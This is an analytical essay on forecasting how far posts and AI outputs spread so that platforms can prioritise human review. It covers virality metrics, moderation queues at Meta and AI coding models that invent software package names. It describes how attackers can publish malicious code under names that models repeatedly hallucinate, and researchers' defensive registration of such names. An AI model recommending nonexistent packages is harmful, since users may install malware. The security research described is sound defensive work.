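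Forecasting only the future part of a cascade is still difficult. In Peng and colleagues' time-ordered test on Twitter, models used two days of activity to forecast the number of retweets in the next two. The best model's typical error was a factor of 2 or 3, depending on which logarithm the researchers used. Peng and colleagues also forecast purchases on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The number of purchases is closer to a count of people affected than of people exposed. Using one day of data on how promoters passed a product along, their model forecast the next day's purchases to within 40 percent of the true number about 55 percent of the time. Such forecasts are possible only where someone records the effects, as a shop records its sales.

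### What counts as a viral meme

*Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* used 37,799 posts from 25 meme communities in eight language groups, collected between March and June 2025. The researchers trained their models on the earliest 80 percent of posts and tested them on the rest.

The researchers scored each post by combining its votes, comments and reposts to other communities with measures of how fast it grew. A clustering algorithm then split the scores into a high and a low group, and the researchers called posts in the high group viral. These made up 4.73 percent of posts in the training data.

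Before combining the counts, the researchers divided each one by its community's number of subscribers. The largest community, r/memes, had 35 million subscribers and the Danish r/dankmark had about 83,000, so a vote in r/dankmark counted about 430 times as much, up to a cap on extreme values. A viral post in this study therefore did unusually well for its community, but it may have reached far fewer people than an ordinary post in r/memes. This is reasonable for studying what makes memes popular, but a gate would need a threshold based on the number of people reached.

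### Two scores for the same forecast

For forecasts made thirty minutes after posting, the best model had a precision-recall area of 0.43 and an ROC area of 0.92 (0.52 and 0.93 in an earlier version of the paper). The ROC area looks close to perfect and the precision-recall area looks mediocre, although both are for the same forecasts.

Both scores start from a list of posts ranked by their predicted chance of going viral. Moving a cut-off down the list flags more posts. The precision-recall area is roughly the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 100 percent. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that random guessing gives an area equal to the base rate. The base rate here is about 0.05, so 0.43 is about nine times the score for random guessing.

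The ROC area compares recall with the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary posts that the model flags. It equals the chance that a random viral post ranks above a random ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5 no matter how rare viral posts are. Because ordinary posts are so numerous, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged posts are ordinary, and the ROC area does not show this.

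Suppose a platform uses a 30-minute forecast to decide which posts to hold for review before they spread further. The example below assumes an illustrative precision of 40 percent and recall of 50 percent. These values are consistent with the study's F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, of 0.44 at 30 minutes. The last column shows the results with the same recall and false-alarm rate if viral posts were one-tenth as common.

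| Out of 10,000 posts | Base rate 4.73% | Base rate 0.473% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viral posts | 473 | 47 |
| Posts held | 591 | 395 |
| Viral posts caught | 236 | 24 |
| Viral posts missed | 237 | 23 |
| Ordinary posts held | 355 | 371 |
| Precision | 40% | 6% |

In the first column, reviewers read about 6 percent of the posts and find half of the viral ones. Reading the same number at random would find only 28 viral posts. In the second column, about 1 in 16 held posts is viral, even though the ROC area would be the same in both columns.

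The platform could lower the cut-off to catch more of the 237 viral posts that the forecast missed. If the scores for viral and ordinary posts followed bell curves of the same width, then with an ROC area of 0.92 the platform would have to hold about 2,700 of the 10,000 posts to catch 90 percent of the viral ones.

The precision-recall area is not always the better score for rare events. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the precision-recall area gives more weight to ranking mistakes near the top of the list, while the ROC area weights all mistakes equally. The precision-recall area therefore suits a gate with few reviewers, which acts only on the top of the list. For a gate that must miss almost nothing, mistakes further down also matter. The precision-recall area can also favour groups in which the target cases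 are common, which is a concern for the Reddit data because virality rates differed between language groups.

### How many people see the post first

All 591 posts in the example had been public for half an hour. Holding them can stop further spread, but it cannot prevent the exposure the forecast relied on. With content alone, the Reddit model's area under the precision-recall curve was only about 0.13, less than three times the level of chance, even though the researchers used a version of Google's Gemini to describe the images, text, humour and cultural references. What they called "network" information helped much more, but it included how a post moved through Reddit's ranking lists, which also happens only after release.

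Much of a typical tweet's audience sees it before a forecast is ready. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, repeatedly recorded the view counts of about 22,000 new tweets. Views came fastest 72 seconds after posting, on average. The median tweet's view count grew by a factor of 3.75 between 20 minutes and 24 hours, so about 27 percent of its first-day views came in the first 20 minutes. In a second sample of about 5,000 tweets, the median time to reach half of the first day's views was 79.5 minutes.

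Most of these tweets had very few views, and posts that spread widely seem to last longer. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) examined misleading posts on X that later received a community note, a correction written by other users. Half of the reposts in the first 36 hours came within 5.75 hours. If reposts declined at a steady rate with that half-life, about 6 percent would come in the first half hour. If views keep pace with reposts, this suggests that roughly 60,000 of the people who see a post that reaches a million would see it before a forecast made at 30 minutes. If the views came as quickly as a typical tweet's, more than 270,000 would.

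The gate rule changes slightly if N₀ people have already been affected when the review ends. The review then prevents an expected harm of p × h × (N − N₀) × q. In the example of a million people, most of the benefit would remain if a reviewer could act at once. A platform can therefore use early growth to decide what to review, and Meta ranks its review queues by predicted views.

Moderation has often been much slower than forecasting. Community notes cut later reposts by 62 percent on average, but only 13.5 percent of them appeared before the 5.75-hour mark. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) estimated that the Facebook posts it tracked had reached more than three quarters of their potential engagement by the time they were removed. Removing a viral post prevented 7,289 further engagements on average, compared with 151 for other posts, but viral posts took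 longer to remove. Better forecasts would have helped there only if they had led to faster reviews.

A platform can also limit spread without forecasting it. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) modelled a "virality circuit breaker", which stops a post at a fixed number of engagements until a moderator approves it. By Cheng and colleagues' figures, a limit of 100 reshares would send about 9 percent of the Facebook photos in their data to review, including every photo that was going to spread further (100 percent recall). The limit would need to count views as well as reshares, because the median page in that data had about 74,000 followers, many of whom could see a photo before anyone reshared it.

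Waiting for a set time is less effective. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* simulated circuit breakers that act after 120 minutes, when a typical tweet has already had more than half of its first day's views. Neither a limit nor an early-growth forecast helps with an output that reaches everyone at once, such as an alert that an app sends to all its users.

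## AI-built web pages on X: testing forecasts on AI output

People made nearly all the posts in the studies above, but a gate for AI outputs needs forecasts that work on what AI systems produce. *The Single-File Test* is a small attempt at such forecasting. Between December 2025 and February 2026, its author, Diego Cabezas Palacios, gave four AI models the same 17 web-page tasks and posted the results on X. He then checked whether anything known beforehand would have predicted how many views each post got.

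### Seventeen posts from one account

Each experiment began with one request, such as to build a game like Flappy Bird or simulate a basketball free throw. The models were GPT-5.1 (later GPT-5.2), Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, all in modes that reason before answering. Each model had one attempt per request, which produced 68 pages. Cabezas Palacios scored the pages for how closely they followed the request, how well they worked and how good they looked.

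Each post was a video of the four pages running side by side, set to an AI-generated song about the results. The 68 pages therefore have only 17 audience figures, each for four pages together. The figures are impressions in the first 24 hours, the number of times X showed the post, so one person can count several times.

The posts averaged 50,188 impressions, but 12 of the 17 got fewer than 50,000. Impressions ranged from 214 to 206,661.

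A screening step first narrowed a wide pool of possible predictors, which included the quality scores. The final model used four: the average time the AI models spent reasoning, the share of their response time spent reasoning, the music software version, and the song's tempo. Cabezas Palacios trained the model on 16 of the 17 posts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until every post had been tested once.

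The forecasts were off by 46,874 impressions on average, almost as much as the average post received. R² was −0.377. Predicting each post from the average of the other 16 would have given an R² of 1 − (17/16)² = −0.13, so the model did worse than a forecast that used no predictors. This may be partly because the model was fitted to the logarithm of impressions, which tends to make forecasts too low for the few very large posts.

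The result would probably have been even worse if the held-out posts had also been excluded from the screening step, which used all 17 posts. The same records did contain other information, since knowing only which model had written a page predicted its length in lines with an R² of 0.576.

### Why more followers went with fewer views

The account's follower count had a correlation of −0.828 with impressions. Taken literally, this would mean that gaining followers cost the account views.

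The passage of time is a more likely explanation. The account grew from 3,570 to 5,143 followers over the eight weeks, so a higher follower count meant a later post, and the early posts did better than the late ones. The TikTok follower count had an almost equally strong correlation with impressions on X (−0.80), but that account grew only from 64 to 95 followers, and 31 extra people on another app can't have cut the audience on X by tens of thousands.

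The data do not show why the early posts did better. The novelty may have worn off, X may have changed how it ranks posts, or the later topics may have been less appealing. Early hits also attract followers, so every later post starts with a higher count.

The correlation of −0.828 was calculated from 17 posts after their audiences were known. It corresponds to an R² of 0.69, higher than the best Twitter result of 0.48, but a forecaster who applied it to another growing account would predict smaller and smaller audiences as the account grew. Cabezas Palacios left follower count out of the final model because it mostly reflected time and context.

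### What so small a sample can show

Seventeen posts are too few to rule out modest effects. A sample of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.3 between a technical measure and impressions only about one time in five at the usual significance level. That correlation corresponds to an R² of 0.09, more than all the content information contributed in the large Twitter study. Posts about visually simple tasks averaged 57,510 impressions and posts about complex ones averaged 26,392, but even a gap that large could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

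Data from a single account also can't show how much it matters who posts, but they do fit the case of a publisher who wants to know which of its own posts will spread. The most informative result may be that posts from the same account, in the same format and on the same twice-weekly schedule, differed by a factor of nearly a thousand.

Much larger samples exist for the simpler question of whether AI-written posts spread differently from others. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used a detector to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had shaped the text. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts got 1.5 percent more reactions and comments. At that rate, a post scoring 1 would get about 16 percent more than a post by the same author scoring 0. The top 1 percent of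 posts got at least 5,074 reactions and comments, about 67 times the median, so AI use explains very little of the difference between them and the rest. AI use may not cause the 16 percent difference either, since people may use AI more for posts they care about.

Misleading posts may be different. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examines 82,076 posts that X users flagged through Community Notes. The AI-generated ones came more often from smaller accounts, yet were significantly more likely to go viral. A gate that checked only large accounts would miss many of them. The sample may exaggerate this, because a small account's post has to attract attention before anyone can flag it.

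### Language models as forecasters

The simplest way to forecast with a language model is to show it a post and ask for a prediction. *Reddit-V* (El-amrany, Brust and colleagues, 2025) did this with eight small open models and 27,587 Reddit posts. The paper counted a post as viral if it was in the top 20 percent for both upvotes and comments, and 13 percent of posts were.

The eight models had no examples to learn from, and their "balanced F1" scores ranged from 0.333 to 0.399. The paper does not define this score. If it gives viral and ordinary posts equal weight, a program that always gives the same answer scores 0.333 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Five of the models scored below 0.34, so they were probably giving the same answer to almost every post. Two image-and-text models trained on the data scored 0.475 and 0.436, which on this reading is still below a coin toss.

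El-amrany and colleagues describe the task as forecasting before any engagement, but their prompt included upvotes from the first hour, the number of crossposts and the tone of the comments. The language models did badly even with this information, which would not be available to a check run before release.

*Forecasting the Buzz* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a better way to use language models when predicting the total views of 7,532 Weibo hashtags from their text and time of posting. The researchers trained on the earliest 80 percent of the hashtags and tested on the rest. They first showed language models a few examples and asked them to predict the number of views. Then they asked instead for a written explanation of how a hashtag's topic, audience and timing would affect its popularity, and fed this to LightGBM, a standard forecasting method that combines many decision trees.

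| Method | Typical error (factor) | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, asked for a number | 4.9 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, asked for a number | 6.1 | 0.07 |
| LightGBM alone | 2.88 | 0.28 |
| LightGBM with o3-mini's explanations | 2.80 | 0.36 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the forecasts put the hashtags in exactly the right order, and 0 means the order was no better than random. The explanations improved the ranking by 30 percent but hardly reduced the errors. Explanations from a small Llama model were much less useful than those from o3-mini, so today's far stronger models may well produce more useful explanations.

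The inputs contained nothing from after posting, but the choice of hashtags relied on later information. All of them had trended, which nobody could have known when they were first posted. A gate would first have to identify such hashtags among the far larger number that never trend.

Language models also lack news from after their training. Somvanshi and colleagues used a small language model to turn the text of Reddit posts into numbers, and adding the surging Wikipedia topics improved their results little. Adding each post's year raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.343 to 0.355, and adding the topics as well raised it only to 0.358, a gain small enough to be chance. All of this information was available at the time of posting, but the year would not help forecast next year's posts, because there would be no posts from that year to train on.

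*Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between language models and other methods. On threads from the social network Bluesky, a neural network built to process the tree of replies predicted popularity better than language models did. This was true whether the researchers simply asked the language models for a prediction, showed them four similar threads or trained them for the task, and even when only the opening post was available.

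That network also needed early replies to predict well. Among other things, it predicted how many different people would join a thread, which is closer to reach than a count of likes. If the researchers used natural logarithms, its predictions for Reddit's r/Futurology were typically off by a factor of 3.9 from the opening post alone and 1.9 after three hours.

The most favourable result is for video. *Large Language Models Are Natural Video Popularity Predictors* (Kayal et al., 2025) reports 85.5 percent accuracy from combining a language model with a neural network's predictions. But accuracy alone does not show how many of the largest cases a gate would catch. Overall, language models look useful alongside older forecasting methods, but there is little sign that they can replace them.

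Some recent work leaves out audience size. *Fractional Physics-Informed Neural Networks to Model Social Media Virality* (Koong and Karniadakis, 2026) modelled how 434 posts on X grew over 24 hours. It divided each post's engagement by its own peak, so a post that peaked at 25 likes, comments and reposts could have the same curve as one that peaked at 17,189. The model closely reproduced 64 percent of the curves in the test set, against 44 percent for the best older method. It uses growth in the first hour and predicts "only shape conditional on scale". Reviewers could use it to work out how quickly they must act on a post, but not to decide which post to review.

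### What a developer does not know

The results for Twitter and for the furniture brands that Singh and colleagues studied suggest that much of an output's reach depends on who posts it. These results cannot be turned into a general percentage, because R² depends on how much the accounts in a sample differ from one another.

The platform matters too. Cabezas Palacios also posted the 17 videos elsewhere, and they averaged 408 views on TikTok and 122 on YouTube Shorts. The X account had about four or five times as many followers as the YouTube account, but its posts got about 400 times as many views. Part of this gap may come from how the platforms count views and from the format, since the wide videos filled only the middle of a vertical screen on TikTok and YouTube Shorts. The decline on X over eight weeks suggests timing can also matter.

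Content can predict engagement better than it did on Twitter. *Predicting Engagement with Sponsored Content Across Account Types on Instagram* (2026), which covers more than 15 million posts, reports an R² of 0.40 for likes and 0.49 for comments from the post alone. The researchers also trained separate models for different types and sizes of account, which requires knowing something about who is posting. Among individual creators, content was least informative for those with the largest followings, whose faulty posts could do the most harm.

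A developer whose chatbot writes a paragraph for a user usually knows less than any of these forecasters. The user may never publish the text. If they do, the developer may not know which account or platform they use, when they post it, or what they change first.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for a paragraph about a recalled car seat. Of these, 990 just read it, nine post it to 200 followers each, and one puts it in a newsletter with 500,000 subscribers. The average reach is about 500 people, and if the requests look alike, that is the developer's best forecast for every paragraph. The newsletter's editor already knows how many subscribers it has.

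Sometimes the developer has this information. The editor may mention the newsletter in the request, or an AI agent may publish the text itself, in which case the developer knows the account and platform before the post goes out. A gate based on reach will therefore usually work better at publication than at generation. The developer can more easily see how often its system gives the same answer to different people. A repeated error can affect many users even if nobody posts it.

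## Invented software package names: one error repeated to many users

Programmers build most software partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code that anyone can install by name with one command. Python packages mostly come from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript packages from one called npm. AI models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Each of these answers goes to one person, who may never share it, but the same model can give the same invented name to many others.

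Usually an invented package name causes only a failed installation and some lost time. But almost anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm under an unused name. If someone publishes malicious code under a name that models keep generating, people who follow the models' suggestions will install it.

### How often the same name comes back

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tested 16 models on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and on tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. The models wrote 576,000 code samples and made 2.23 million package recommendations, 19.7 percent of them for packages that did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open-source ones.

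The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. Of the invented names, 43 percent came back every time and 39 percent never did. When the prompt stayed the same, an invented name therefore tended to recur either almost always or almost never. These shares imply that the average name reappeared in about half of the repeats.

Those models are long out of date. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts through five newer models in April 2026, collected 199,840 answers, and checked the package names against the live registries in November.

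| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of answers with an invented name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented mentions but the lowest share of affected answers, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5 percent of the prompts. The share of affected answers is the better guide to how many people receive an invented name. Stronger models have come out since, and Churilov did not test coding agents that can look packages up, so current systems may do better.

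Errors in counting can easily distort these rates. Earlier versions of Churilov's study gave rates about a quarter higher, largely because they counted some correct references to real packages as inventions. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that people run on their own computers, a checking program flagged 179 of 823 names as invented, but half of the flagged names existed.

Churilov's study ran each prompt only once per model, so it cannot show how often an identical prompt produces the same invented name. It does show that some names recur across prompts and models. The five models had 104 invented names in common. These were less than 5 percent of the 2,282 different invented names but 42 percent of all mentions of invented names, so a reviewer who dealt with only those 104 would have removed a large part of the problem.

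### From one answer to everyone who asks

An answer with an invented package name may reach only the person who asked, so a gate that ranked single answers by reach would put it at the bottom of the list. The behaviour that produced the answer, meaning the model's tendency to make a certain error on a certain kind of question, can reach everyone who asks that question. The number of people it affects is roughly

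people affected = people who ask × rate of the error × share who act on it

Suppose 1,000,000 people ask a coding assistant how to do the same task, 2 percent of them get the same invented package name, and 10 percent of those try to install it. The error then affects 1,000,000 × 2% × 10% = 2,000 people.

The rate here is for one error on one kind of question, while the last column of the table covers all invented names together, over a broad mix of questions. On that mix, an average name among the 104 came up about once per 7,700 answers, but it would come up much more often among people who ask the questions that trigger it.

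Reviewing the behaviour can be worthwhile even when reviewing any single answer is not. Suppose each affected person loses €50 worth of time. The expected harm from one answer is 0.02 × 0.10 × €50 = €0.10, too little to justify the €40 review in the earlier refund example. Across the forecast million askers, the expected harm is €100,000. If a specialist's €3,000 attempt to find and correct the error has an 80 percent chance of success, the expected savings cover its cost once 37,500 people ask the question. The forecast could therefore be 25 times too high without changing the decision.

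This total should be easier to forecast than the spread of a single post, because people get their answers separately instead of passing them on to each other. If the answers are independent, chance variations largely cancel out, and the standard deviation around the expected 2,000 people is only about 45. Overestimating any of the three factors by 5 percent makes the total 5 percent too high, whereas the same error in a post's contagiousness could double the forecast of its spread.

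But the errors still multiply. If each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of 2, independently of the others, the result will typically be off by a factor of a little over 3.

### What the developer has to know

A developer can measure the error rate before release by asking the model the same question many times, which is like running Music Lab's parallel worlds with very little effort. If the true rate is 2 percent, 150 test answers have a 95 percent chance of containing the error at least once, and 1,000 will usually give an estimate between about 1 and 3 percent. Invented package names are unusually easy to detect because software can look up each name in the registry, whereas detecting a wrong medicine dose requires someone who knows the right one.

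The test questions have to resemble what users ask. In Churilov's data, prompts written by a language model produced invented names at roughly twice the rate of Stack Overflow questions. Results also don't carry over reliably from one generation of models to the next. Spracklen and colleagues found more invented names in JavaScript than in Python, while Churilov found the opposite for all five newer models. The rate also depends on settings, and rose to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 when Spracklen and colleagues set the randomness of its answers to the maximum.

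The developer needs usage records to estimate how many people will ask. It has to count people rather than messages, and group differently worded questions that lead to the same error. Past demand is probably a good guide for common questions, but a much weaker one for questions about a tool released last week.

A developer may have none of the necessary usage data for a model that people run on their own computers. The five models in Churilov's study come from four companies, so no company's records cover everyone who might receive one of the 104 shared names. If one company corrected the error in its own models, the other companies' users would still be exposed.

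### Downloads of a harmless test package

The share of people who act on the error is the hardest factor to estimate, because a chatbot's developer doesn't usually see what users do with an answer. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security company Lasso Security. He had repeatedly seen AI models tell people to install a Python package called huggingface-cli. A real tool has that name, but it installs with a different command, and PyPI had no package called huggingface-cli. In December 2023 Lanyado published an empty package there under that name.

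Lanyado's package got more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months, according to his *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Security scanners download new packages automatically, so he also published a package with a meaningless name to see how many downloads came from scanners. Slashdot's *AI Hallucinated a Dependency* quotes a lower figure from the news site The Register, more than 15,000 authentic downloads over the same period.

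Scanners probably do not explain even the lower figure, about 165 downloads a day. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that a new npm package nobody wants typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day and then none. The comparison is rough because npm is a different registry and his figures are from two years later.

It is much less clear how many people the downloads represent. One person can install a package many times, and companies' automated systems reinstall packages whenever they rebuild their software. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* notes that the downloads may not have come from AI-generated code. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) reports that the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a project of the Chinese company Alibaba, told readers to install huggingface-cli. Anyone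 who followed those instructions added to the count without asking an AI model anything. Others may have known the real tool's name and guessed the command.

Nobody counted how many people had received the invented name, so the experiment cannot show what share of them acted on it. The 10 percent in the worked example is an assumption. The error would affect 200 people at 1 percent and 10,000 at 50 percent. Coding agents may raise the share, because they can install packages themselves. They should also make it easier to measure, because their records show which commands they ran.

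The security risk also depends on whether anyone publishes a package under the invented name. Churilov found that people had published packages under 25 of the 2,282 names (roughly 1 percent) within about six months. At least one contained malware, while others may have come from researchers or defenders who wanted to keep attackers from using the names.

This risk does not average out across users, because they all depend on what happens to the same package name. If the chance of a malicious package is 1 percent and 2,000 people would install it, the expected number of victims is 20. But the actual number will be zero if the package is harmless and up to 2,000 if it is malicious. A reviewer who saw only the forecast of 20 would miss how bad the unlikely case could be.

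### Choosing a reply as a policy

Anthropic applies similar reasoning in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document it uses to train its Claude models. It lists eight considerations for weighing a possible harm, including its probability, its severity and "how many people are affected", but gives no numbers or fixed weights. Claude is supposed to weigh these against the benefits of helping.

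The authors also recommend that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, because so many people write to Claude that its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". For example, they think it is probably fine to answer a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, since most people who ask are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find. They add that some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others.

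This exercise requires an idea of who is asking, but not how many people are asking. If the mix of people stays the same, the harms and benefits of a reply both grow in proportion to their number, so the best reply is usually the same for a thousand people as for a million. The number matters when there is a fixed cost, such as €3,000 for a specialist's time. A model can therefore choose its replies as policies without forecasting reach, but a company needs the forecast to decide which behaviours its staff should examine.

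Imagining the senders also does little to catch an invented package name. Nearly everyone who asks has good intentions, and the problem is an error that the model fails to detect. Askell and colleagues do discuss repeated mistakes elsewhere, warning that Claude's errors can "be duplicated across conversations" and giving this as one reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgement. They also argue that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so.

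A model that sees one conversation at a time can't count how many other users are asking the same thing. Askell and colleagues point out that Anthropic has "visibility into patterns across many interactions", which individual conversations may not reveal. The company is therefore much better placed than the model to supply the first factor in the calculation, the number of users asking.

### Rare questions and published answers

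The approach suits common questions, because a developer can count how many people ask them and test the answers in advance. It works badly for rare questions, because testing can find an error only if someone thinks to ask the question that triggers it. Churilov's study found 104 invented names that all five models produced. The other 2,178 names averaged fewer than two mentions each but together made up 58 percent of the invented mentions.

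A developer can still forecast how many answers to rare questions will contain an invented package name. At the rates in the table, a million varied coding questions would produce about 21,000 to 34,000 such answers. But a reviewer can't tell from this total which answers contain the errors, so the remedy has to apply to every answer.

One remedy is retrieval, finding relevant information and giving it to the model before it answers. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), retrieval reduced the average share of invented Python packages from 24.7 to 11.5 percent across eight models, some of them very small. Software could also check every package name against the registry before the user sees it. But Spracklen and colleagues warn that this check does not catch a name under which someone has already published malicious code.

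The sum counts only the people who ask, so it also fails when an answer affects others. A single programmer may put the faulty code into software that a million people use. The forecast then has to include everyone who depends on that software.

Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, traced a case in which an AI-written text itself spread. On 17 October 2025 someone added 47 AI-written "skill" files, which are instructions for AI agents, to a public project on the code-sharing site GitHub. At least two of the files included an instruction to run an npm package called react-codeshift, which did not exist. The name seems to blend those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

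By mid-January 2026 the invented name appeared in 237 projects. About 100 of them were direct copies of the original project, one user had copied the file into more than 30 projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese. Counting the people who asked the AI for the files would have given a forecast of at most one person affected, because everyone else got them by copying. Forecasting how many people will copy a file is much more like forecasting how far a post will spread.

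Even in this case, far fewer people acted on the error than were exposed to it. Eriksen published a harmless package under the name before an attacker could. It had about 74 downloads on the first day and then one to four a day, and he attributes these later downloads to agents following the instructions. He found no sign that anyone had reviewed the 47 files before they went public. Searching the registry for each package name before publication would have exposed the mistake.

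## Meta's review queues: ranking posts by predicted views

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses predicted views to decide what its human reviewers look at. They can check only a tiny share of what people post. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, give figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. If the reviewers split all the posts and each worked 160 hours a month, they would have about a seventh of a second per post.

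Meta uses predicted reach to help order posts that may break its rules for a first human review, and to help choose which planned removals get a second look under a programme called cross-check. A high forecast counts in favour of review in both cases, because a harmful post with a large audience can hurt many people, and removing a harmless one takes it away from many people. The posts are already public, so the forecasts can use their early growth.

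### Integrity value

Software removes posts that clearly break the rules and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to plan this work. Each doubtful post joins a queue of similar posts, such as those in the same language with the same suspected violation. When a reviewer becomes free, the system assigns them the post with the highest priority, and it can reorder the queue as new information comes in.

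One score for setting the priority, known as integrity value, can be written as

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The ranking leaves out past views because a review can no longer prevent them. The constant keeps a very harmful post from dropping to the bottom of the queue just because few people are likely to see it.

Suppose the constant is 1,000 and two posts are waiting. One advertises a fake diet pill, has a severity of 1 and will probably get 100,000 more views. The other gives a woman's home address and urges people to attack her. It has a severity of 40 and will probably get 2,000 more views. The advertisement scores 101,000 and the threat scores 120,000, so the threat is reviewed first. Without the constant, the scores would be 100,000 and 80,000, and the advertisement would be reviewed first. The order therefore depends on value judgements as well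 as the forecast.

In the terms of the basic gate rule, this formula includes N and h but leaves out p, the probability that the post breaks the rules. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) lists three rankings that platforms use in practice: the probability of a violation alone, that probability multiplied by views in the most recent period, and that probability multiplied by predicted remaining views. None of the three includes severity. Makhijani and colleagues describe a "review value" based on predicted views, severity and the time a review takes, which is close to ranking by the harm prevented per minute of work.

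Managers can also add weights for particular topics. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a queue that multiplied predicted views by a bonus for posts that were probably about civic matters, health or COVID. With a weight of 4, a post that was certainly about health ranked as if it would get four times as many views. This achieved at least half of the possible gain in reviewing widely seen posts on those topics, with only a modest drop in coverage of widely seen posts overall.

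### What the view predictor uses

The most detailed public account of such a predictor comes from Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues (2020), in *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons*, most of whom worked at Meta. Their model used 1,889 inputs. The researchers measured how much each group of inputs contributed to forecasts of a post's views:

| Information | Share of importance |
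| --- | --- |
| Views of the post so far | 53% |
| The page that posted it, such as its followers | 16% |
| Other facts, such as the post's age | 10% |
| Views of the page's other posts | 9% |
| Ratios such as comments to shares | 7% |
| Shares, comments and reactions so far | 4% |
| The post's content | 1% |

As with retweets and Facebook photos, early growth and the poster mattered far more than the content. The model used only limited features of the content, such as media type, language and the number of users mentioned.

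The model can forecast views over any period, which helps when a post may wait hours or days for a reviewer. If V is the total number of views still to come, the number that will come within the next d days is

V × (1 − e^(−αd))

α measures how fast interest in a post fades, and its median in the data was about 1 per day. At that rate, a post gets 22 percent of its remaining views during a six-hour wait for review, 63 percent during a one-day wait and 95 percent during a three-day wait. A forecast of the final view count alone would not show which posts are urgent.

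### Large errors, mostly the right order

Haimovich and colleagues tested the model on 100,000 posts from public pages that moderators had reviewed and found harmless. Its median error was 56.5 percent, compared with 69.8 percent for an adapted version of SEISMIC, the retweet model described earlier.

The same forecasts were much better at ranking posts, with a rank correlation of 0.821. If this is Kendall's τ, the measure used for SEISMIC, the model ordered about 91 percent of all pairs of posts correctly. Inaccurate forecasts can still rank posts well because posts differ so much in popularity. If one post will get 10,000 views and another a million, a forecast three times too high for the first and three times too low for the second still ranks them correctly. The forecasts often put posts with similar audiences in the wrong order, but this matters little. If a reviewer checks a post that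 will get 100,000 views before one that will get 120,000, the two differ by only 20,000 views.

As a rough guide, suppose again that forecasts and outcomes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With this rank correlation, reviewing the 1 percent of posts with the highest forecasts would catch nearly all of the 0.1 percent that get the most views. The same calculation gave about half for the best advance forecasts on Twitter. Meta would probably catch a smaller share in practice, because the rank correlation was slightly lower (0.796) among posts with more than 1,000 views. The test also left out ordinary users, whose posts are harder to forecast, and posts that broke the rules, which are the ones reviewers look for.

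Forecasts that are consistently too low or too high affect a fixed threshold much more than a ranking. If every forecast were half the true number, a team with time for 1,000 reviews would still pick the same 1,000 posts by ranking them by predicted views. But a rule that sends a post to review when its forecast reaches 100,000 views would miss every post that actually gets between 100,000 and 200,000. If views follow the same power law as reshares did in Cheng and colleagues' Facebook data, that is half of all the posts the rule was meant to catch. Under the same power law, if every forecast were twice the true number, the rule would send about twice as many posts to review as intended.

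Ranking works only if the model's errors leave the order roughly intact. If the model predicts twice as many views as videos will get but is right about text posts, some videos will move ahead of text posts that will get more views. When the score multiplies views by severity or divides them by review time, errors in those estimates can also change the order. A manager also can't use the ranking to decide how many reviewers to hire. Reviewers work down the list until their time runs out, even if the last post they review is trivial or the first one they miss is dangerous.

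Ranking also requires several items to be waiting at once. A system that must release or hold each output as it arrives has nothing to compare it with, so it needs some kind of threshold. Lykouris and Weng propose a moving threshold. They describe the usual practice as two fixed cut-offs on a post's estimated harmfulness. Software removes posts above the upper cut-off, leaves up posts below the lower one, and sends the rest to human reviewers. This creates a backlog on busy days, and on quiet days reviewers may have time for posts that the software never sends them.

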